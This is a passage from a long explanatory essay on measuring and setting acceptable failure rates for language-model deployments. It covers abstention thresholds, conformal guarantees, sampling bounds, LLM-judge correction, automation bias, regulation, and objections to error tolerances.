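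The threshold applies to each answer, not to the average failure rate. In the earlier example of rewarding abstention, a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer gave a threshold of 80%, and the model had a failure rate of 5%. A manager who instead allowed an average failure rate of 20% would also accept the 200 answers with a 60% chance of being right. The average would rise to about 14%, still within the limit, but each of those 200 answers would lose a point on average.

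### Tests that state the penalty

A test can apply the same rule by stating how much a wrong answer costs. OpenAI researchers proposed this in their 2025 preprint. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer of

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With $B = 1$ and this penalty, the threshold in the formula equals $t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula gives 3.

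Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers and told candidates so. The researchers want established tests of language models to do the same, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the best-known rankings still reward guessing. Stating the penalty also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one can come first, depending on what penalty the grader chose. If it is stated, a model that adapts well could score best under every penalty.

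Current models don't reliably adapt to the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence stayed stable as the penalty rose, as it should, because the penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. But the models didn't abstain more often when the penalty made guessing worse than abstaining. Training may help, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt did not produce distinct behaviour for different confidence targets.

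Alternatively, software outside the model can decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared the two approaches at equal yields, using three models and three sets of factual questions. Its method, which improves answering and abstaining separately, had failure rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train the model to abstain. An outside threshold also lets the insurer use one model for both of its tools and change the threshold when costs change.

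### Withholding the least certain answers

To meet a target failure rate, a developer ranks answers by confidence and withholds those at the bottom. The confidence score must usually rank right answers above wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be a true probability.

The developer needs graded answers to find out what failure rate each threshold gives, because the score alone doesn't show it. On a set of real search queries, Bouchard and Chauhan kept only answers that scored at least 0.6. Accuracy rose from 28% to 63%, so more than a third of the remaining answers were still wrong. Even complete agreement can be misleading, as it was with Kohli's nine judges.

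*DelistBench* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on financial records. Models with web search had to determine whether an exchange or company had formally announced by the end of 2020 that a security would be removed from an exchange. If so, they also had to give the date and the reason. A third of the 1,200 records had such an announcement by then, a third had one only later, and a third had none.

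For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict which records were wrong, using clues such as the model's stated confidence, the number of citations and the length of the answer. They used 300 further records to choose the most permissive threshold that kept the failure rate at or below 5%, then applied it unchanged to a final 300. The table gives the results for four of the five models.

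| Model | Yield without human review | Failure rate per accepted record | Model cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.7% | 3.7% | $11.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.7% | 2.5% | $7.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 6.8% | $27.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.7% | 1.2% | $1.81 |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed the 5% target. Choosing the most permissive threshold that passes on one sample favours thresholds that passed by luck. Yao and colleagues point out that their procedure comes with no guarantee for new records.

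### Conformal methods

Conformal methods allow for this luck. They use graded examples to set a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee, and they work with any confidence score, however crude. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied one to systems that search for documents several times before answering. It removes doubtful claims from each answer in four steps:

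1. Collect a calibration set of $n$ questions. For each one, generate an answer, split it into claims, score every claim and label it as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims.
3. Sort these $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest. For a target of $1-\alpha$, use the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

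The method guarantees that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new answers will contain no unsupported claim. This holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the threshold it needs is equally likely to hold any rank among all the thresholds. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the formula picks the 30th threshold, which is the strictest. A new answer needs a stricter one only if its threshold is the strictest of all 31, which happens about 3% of the time.

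Rehman and Yeh used two older models and three question sets, with 30 calibration questions and 30 test questions at a time. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported. With filtering set to a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% were fully supported, as the theory predicts.

However, an empty answer counts as fully supported, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers kept any claim, depending on the model and question set. In the 9.7% case, at least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim, or at least 29% of the non-empty ones. In the 51.4% case, that share was still at least 5%. A user who sees only the non-empty answers therefore doesn't get the 95% reliability that the target suggests. A larger calibration set would permit a less extreme threshold, but it wouldn't improve a score that ranks claims badly.

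*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in some methods that withhold whole answers. These methods limit the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly. If the limit is 5% and the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead controls the failure rate per delivered answer. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many calibration answers would pass and how many of those are wrong. It uses these counts to calculate an upper confidence limit, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the sample. It then chooses the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

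On a set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 11.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% target, its failure rate fell to 4.2% of delivered answers at a yield of 71.6%, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data. No threshold was acceptable for the weaker Vicuna 7B in 99 of the 100 divisions. A program graded the answers by their similarity to a reference, so it may have accepted some answers with a wrong detail.

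Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof corrects for this by requiring more certainty for each threshold, but their experiments used a more lenient version.

### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees are averages over all the cases a system receives. Suppose 95% of the insurer's delivered answers are about cars and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 5% are about floods and 40% of those are wrong. The overall failure rate is 2.95%, so the system meets a 3% target even though it gets 40% of its flood answers wrong.

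The guarantee also requires future questions to resemble the calibration questions. After a storm, half of the delivered answers might concern floods. The overall failure rate would then be 20.5%, even with the same model and threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that current conformal filters were unreliable when the kind of question changed or when the search returned distracting passages.

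The insurer can calibrate flood questions separately, but it then needs more graded examples and has to know in advance which groups of questions matter. It also needs to repeat the calibration after changing the model, the prompt or the documents, just as it would remeasure a judge's error rates.

### Proving a low rate by sampling

The most direct way to demonstrate a failure rate is to grade a random sample of delivered answers. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of finding no failures among $n$ answers is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

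$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 answers are checked and none fails, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That 1% is called the 95% upper limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, or 250 hours of checking at five minutes per answer. Each failure found increases the number of answers required.

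| Failures found | Sample needed to show a rate under 1% | Sample needed to show a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The insurer should fix the sample size before testing, because a tester who keeps adding answers until the sample passes will eventually approve some bad systems.

A system that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 will contain no failures only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.01%, that rises to 74%. A system therefore has a good chance of passing only if it is much better than the target or the sample is much larger than the minimum.

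The number of answers needed also depends on the formula. The limit above is the exact one for a simple count of failures, and Dong and Shinnou use it in their better-performing version. Their other version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is easier to calculate but much more cautious when failures are rare. With it, showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million answers without a failure.

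All of this assumes that the graders are right. If they miss half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean answers show only that the rate is below 0.2%. Doctors in the simulation of patient messages missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. Graders therefore need enough time and access to the sources, and someone should test them with known errors.

### Correcting a judge's count

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but the share it flags as wrong isn't the failure rate. Suppose a judge flags 10% of the insurer's answers. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it flags, is 0.8. Its specificity, the share of right answers it leaves alone, is 0.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

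$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.8 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 6.7\%$$

If 67 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge flags about 53 of the wrong ones and about 47 of the 933 right ones. Nearly half of its roughly 100 flags are therefore false alarms.

The insurer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of more than five percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all the insurer's answers are right, so a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many flags. Grading about 177 right answers and 23 wrong ones instead would reduce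 the margin to about four points with the same total of 200. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to find the best split between right and wrong answers.

The method is poorly suited to very low failure rates. A judge with 95% specificity flags about 5% of answers even if none are wrong, so it can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from zero without a very large graded sample. The correction also fails if new errors are harder to spot than those in the graded sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration will work for several models, and notes that when two models are nearly equal, a small remaining bias can rank the worse one higher.

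### How much human grading a judge can replace

A judge can still make human grading go further. People grade a random sample, the judge grades that sample and many more answers, and the insurer uses the differences on the shared sample to correct the judge's overall figure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. If the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is $\rho$, the human labels are worth at most

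$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many labels without a judge. They proved that when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at answering, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels, however many answers it grades.

The insurer's judge is about as accurate as the model, giving the correct verdict on 94% of answers while the model is right on 93.3%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.62, which makes 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,640 would be without the judge. That is useful, but the insurer still needs about 610 labels for every 1,000 it needed before.

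In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that savings were often well below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, labels more than doubled in value only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that agrees closely with people can still yield no saving, like the earlier one that accepted every answer.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four labels used without a judge. Checking an amount against the policy may be easier than answering, though ordinary software would usually do this check better than a judge.

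### Many steps

A failure rate that is acceptable for one answer may be unacceptable for a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and one error ruins the result, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, the system needs a failure rate of about 0.01% per step. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 steps without a failure. The developer could instead grade the final results of 300 complete tasks, which contain the same number of steps but may be much quicker to check.

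Fewer tasks fail when errors are clustered than when they are independent. If the 1% of wrong steps all fell in the same 1% of tasks, 99% of tasks would succeed. Checks during a task also help, as the vote at every move did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. A check that caught and corrected 90% of wrong steps would reduce the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, and about 90% of the 100-step tasks would succeed.

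### The full cost of checking 1,000 records

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula for choosing how much to automate. The formula adds the harm from errors in automatically accepted cases, the harm from errors that remain after human review, and the cost of the review. The best threshold for automatic acceptance minimizes this total without sending reviewers more cases than they can handle.

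Most of the numbers come from the DelistBench results, and the calculation also includes the price of model calls. Yao and colleagues did not price human review or errors, so suppose a review costs $10, reviewers get 2% of records wrong, and each wrong record costs the firm $200. The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 records with the same mix as the test.

| Approach | Model calls | Human review | Wrong records left | Cost of errors | Total |
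|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, accept everything | $12 | $0 | 215 | $43,000 | $43,012 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, review 273 | $12 | $2,730 | 32 | $6,400 | $9,142 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, review 343 | $7 | $3,430 | 24 | $4,800 | $8,237 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, review 723 | $2 | $7,230 | 18 | $3,600 | $10,832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, review everything | $12 | $10,000 | 20 | $4,000 | $14,012 |

The price of the model hardly matters. DeepSeek V4 Flash saves $10 in calls compared with Gemini but adds $4,500 in review.

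The best choice depends mainly on the cost of an error. Below about $15 per wrong record, accepting every record without review is cheapest. Above that, the cheapest option is Gemini with review up to about $80, DeepSeek V4 Pro with review up to about $650, and DeepSeek V4 Flash with review beyond that. As errors become more expensive, the best system accepts fewer records without review. The exact order of the models is uncertain, because the three systems with review made only eight, five and one errors among the records they accepted. Gemini's eight errors in 218 accepted records are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6.5%, so its observed rate of 3.7% doesn't demonstrate that it meets the 5% target.

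The average also doesn't show where the errors are. The published figures imply that all eight of Gemini's errors were among the 18 real delistings it accepted, and that the other 200 accepted records were right. Yao and colleagues recommend having a person check every reported delisting. That would catch wrong dates and reasons, but not delistings the model missed.

Real databases contain far fewer delistings than the test set does. If 20 in 1,000 records were delistings and Gemini accepted each kind of record as often as before, it would accept about 960 records with fewer than two errors among them, a failure rate of about 0.2%. The firm would review only the other 40 or so, and the total cost, including errors, would be roughly $900. But the firm is looking for delistings, and 44% of those accepted without review would still be wrong.

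Even the $900 figure depends on the 200 other records that Gemini got right. With no errors in 200 records, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which could add 14 wrong records and almost $3,000. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would have to check about 3,000 such records, which would cost $30,000.

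## The case for tolerances and the objections to it

Proving that a failure rate is very low can cost more than the errors would, so a firm that uses a model has to decide how much risk it will accept. A tolerance is the highest failure rate the firm accepts for a particular use, given what an error would cost. Most objections to tolerances are about who suffers from the errors and who decides how many are acceptable, not about whether errors will happen.

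### The argument for tolerances

The alternative to a model is usually a person or an older tool, which also makes errors. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a human baseline when a system will assist or replace people. It acknowledges that this is difficult because people and software do tasks differently. For example, doctors make errors in their notes, but not always the same errors a model makes.

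Suppose an insurer's staff answer 10,000 questions a month and get 2% wrong, while a chatbot would get 1% wrong. If the insurer waits to deploy the chatbot until it makes no errors, customers receive 200 wrong answers a month instead of 100. This comparison assumes that the errors are equally harmful, which would be false if staff mostly got small details wrong and the chatbot told customers they had cover they didn't have.

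Systems may also never reach zero errors. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes resources. A system that abstained on every question would make no errors, but its yield would be zero.

An error does more harm in some uses than in others. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, suggest hypothetical limits for a large accounting and consulting firm: fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs for audit work, up to five for tax work and up to ten for consulting. They reason that audits feed into regulated disclosures, whereas consultants add their own judgment.

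These limits are hard to interpret because they are set per output. One unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs is one claim in 1,000 if each output contains a single claim, but one in 50,000 if each is a report with 50 claims. The paper also doesn't base the limits on the damage an error could do. A false claim in a consulting report that leads a client to close a factory could do more damage than an error in an audit file, so it would be better to set the limit by how the reader will use the statement than by department.

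Finally, a random sample can show that a system's failure rate is above a stated target such as 1%, whereas nobody can check a promise that the system is "reliable". Every system in use has a failure rate, so if the insurer sets no tolerance, the engineer who picks the confidence threshold in effect sets one, probably without knowing what a wrong answer costs.

### What the rules require

NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no numerical risk tolerance. It defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. Under the framework, organizations should define a reasonable tolerance where no guidelines exist. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to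 remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework 2.0, on December 9, 2026.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding risk-management duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". On a plain reading, a provider can't stop improving a system just because the system meets the provider's own tolerance. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". "Prior" matters because a provider that chose its threshold after seeing the results could always pass.

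The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that accuracy must be "appropriate" and that providers must declare it in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a maximum failure rate. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a legal analysis written during the negotiations, called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and a weighing of costs against benefits. The final Article 9 contains no explicit cost-benefit test.

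These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act set their start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. The insurer's chatbot would probably not be subject to these duties, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

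Aviation rules do contain numbers. For large aeroplanes, European guidance limits the average probability of each type of failure according to its worst effect.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
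| Catastrophic, such as many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators worked out the last limit from the accident record. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100. The guidance describes that assumption as arbitrary. The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For a language model, the equivalent would be that no single misconception may pass every check.

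The numbers don't apply to language models, since aviation regulators don't rely on estimated failure rates for software. They instead require more rigorous development and testing for software whose faults would have worse effects. Testing also could not establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because by the $3/n$ rule it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

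Courts judge each error individually. A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments. Someone who files an invented case can't escape a penalty by showing that 9,999 earlier citations were real. Strictly, the offence is failing to check, and checking takes minutes. The duty therefore allows an error tolerance for the research tool, as long as the lawyer removes any invented cases before filing.

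Companies can also be liable for a single wrong answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about claiming a bereavement discount. The tribunal found the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The insurer can include such payments in the cost of a wrong answer when it sets its threshold, but a low average failure rate doesn't cancel what it owes a customer who got a wrong answer.

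### Errors concentrated on certain people or topics

A tolerance set for the average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program misclassified about 12% of all faces, but 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs classified images, but a language model's average can hide the same kind of gap. NIST lists failing to account for differences between groups as a pitfall of measurement, and Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

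The average also does not show whether errors fall on the questions where a wrong answer costs the most. Suppose a wrong answer would cost £50 on 90% of the insurer's questions and £5,000 on the other 10%, and the overall failure rate is 1%. If the errors are spread evenly, they cost an average of £5.45 per answer. If they all fall on the £5,000 questions, the average is £50, about nine times as much at the same failure rate.

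Separate tolerances for different groups and topics would solve much of this problem, but only for groups that the insurer thinks to check and that ask enough questions to measure. It might compare car and flood questions, for example, and never notice that the chatbot misunderstands customers who write in a second language. The objection is a good reason to reject a single overall tolerance but a weaker one to reject tolerances altogether, because the insurer can apply its limit to each group it can measure and have staff answer questions from the rest.

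### Reviewers who stop looking

Many firms plan to have people catch the errors that remain, but reviewers may become less careful as errors become rarer. Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid.

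Wrong suggestions mislead experts too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Errors are harder to find when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last response, which suggests many of the misses were hasty keystrokes. Someone reading a chatbot's drafts can usually go back and correct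 a mistake, so the effect may be smaller there.

Even if reviewers do relax, fewer errors may get through. If a model is wrong with probability $q$ and reviewers miss a share $m$ of its errors, then

$$\text{failure rate after review} = q \times m$$

In Wolfe's experiment, when tools became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose about fourfold, but the share of all images with a missed tool fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. Better models make the final result worse only if the miss rate $m$ rises by a larger factor than the error rate $q$ falls. The doctors who reviewed AI drafts of patient messages already missed about two-thirds of the planted errors, so their miss rate could rise by a factor of at most 1.5.

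The greater danger is that a firm relies on a review that catches few errors. If the insurer's model is wrong 1% of the time and the insurer assumes that staff catch 90% of the errors, it expects a failure rate of 0.1%. If staff catch only a third, the rate is 0.67%. The insurer should therefore apply its tolerance to the error rate after review and measure that rate directly. It can also plant known errors among the drafts, as airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

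The law relies more on awareness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. That seems right, because a provider's warning doesn't give a reviewer with hundreds of drafts more time to read them.

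### Who sets the tolerance and who bears the harm

A company that sets its own tolerance has a reason to ignore harm to other people. The insurer's 99% threshold for its chatbot came from a saving of £5 per right answer and a cost of £495 per wrong one. If customers bear £400 of that cost and the insurer counts only its own £95, the threshold drops to $95/100$, or 95%. The chatbot would then give answers with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, instead of 1%.

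The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organization, raised the problem in 2022 in comments on a draft of NIST's framework. It asked NIST to address the conflict between organizations that want profits and unequal societies whose members differ in how much risk they tolerate. It also wanted more guidance on whether to use AI at all or do the job without it. In the final text, NIST says that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy a system. But the framework is voluntary and gives those parties no power to refuse deployment.

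Liability could make the company count the whole cost, but customers have to discover the error and pursue a claim. If only one wrong answer in 40 leads to a claim, the insurer repays an average of £10 of the £400, which raises its threshold only from 95% to about 95.5%. Disclosure may also fail to reach customers, because the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires goes into instructions for the company that uses the system.

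This is the most serious objection, because better measurement doesn't resolve it. But without a stated tolerance, the company still decides how many errors to allow, and outsiders have less to object to. The insurer should publish its tolerance and the costs behind it, and a regulator or an independent body should set the limit for serious harms. A customer who doesn't accept the risk should also be able to reach a person without paying more.

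### One model in many companies

A failure rate that looks tolerable to each company can be dangerous when thousands of them use the same model. Suppose 1,000 insurers have chatbots that each give wrong advice about flood claims on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten insurers have a problem on a typical day. If the chatbots share a model and all fail together, all 1,000 insurers have a problem on the same one day in 100. The average is the same, but an emergency helpline that could cope with customers of ten insurers would be overwhelmed by customers of 1,000. A customer wrongly turned away by one company would get the same wrong answer from the next.

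Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world.

Sharing a model has advantages too. One correction can repair every copy, and companies can pool their tests. If each of the 1,000 insurers graded 300 answers and found no errors, together they could show a failure rate below about one in 100,000. Grading that many answers would be too expensive for any one of them. But the pooled results would be poor evidence about faults introduced by a later update.

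Systems used at scale therefore also need a limit on how many deployments may fail at once. No single insurer can set that limit. NIST points out that developers often don't know how customers will use their systems, and that customers may not recognise the risks of their own use. The developer can release updates to a few customers first and keep the previous version available. A backup from a different developer helps less than it appears to, because models from different developers make many of the same errors.

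### Guessing the cost of a disaster

The threshold formula uses the average cost of a wrong answer, and a rare disaster can make up most of that average. Suppose the insurer has examined 300 wrong answers and estimated an average cost of £495. None of them left a family without cover for the loss of a £300,000 house. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 1% of wrong answers could still have that result, which would add £3,000 to the average. The threshold would then rise from 99% to about 99.86%, lowering the highest acceptable chance of error from one in 100 to one in 700.

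The insurer can't tell from its data which figure is right. NIST accepts that its framework may not be readily applicable where organizations can't yet specify a tolerance. A defender of tolerances can reply that the insurer implicitly guesses the cost whether it uses the chatbot or rejects it. A more practical reply is that aviation's limits rank failures by severity without putting a price on a crash. Those limits differ by factors of 100, so a moderate mistake about the cost of a failure doesn't change its category. The objection is convincing against a tolerance of 0.14% presented as exact, but less convincing against a rule that questions about whether someone is covered need a much lower failure rate than questions about office hours.

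### Uses that need an exact method or a person

Some uses should have no tolerance, meaning that no measured failure rate would justify relying on a model alone. The clearest cases are tasks that ordinary software can do exactly. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend sending calculations and lookups to such tools. An insurer that used even a very accurate model to add up a payout or check that a court decision exists would be accepting errors it could easily avoid.

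The decision is harder when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and no exact method covers the whole task. To show that a model makes fewer than one fatal dosing error in 10 million prescriptions, a hospital would need to check about 30 million prescriptions and find no such error. It can't run that test before it starts using the model. A model could still draft the prescription, but ordinary software should check the dose against fixed limits and a pharmacist should approve it.

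For other decisions, accuracy isn't the only concern. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A customer whose insurance claim is rejected may want someone who can explain the decision and change it, even if a model would have been right more often. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also forbids acting on a remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule applies whatever the system's error rate, but the law allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to someone losing their freedom.

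A human decision doesn't bring the failure rate to zero either. Two officers may both approve a false match if each assumes the other will look closely, so an agency that requires two checks still needs to test how many false matches get past both.
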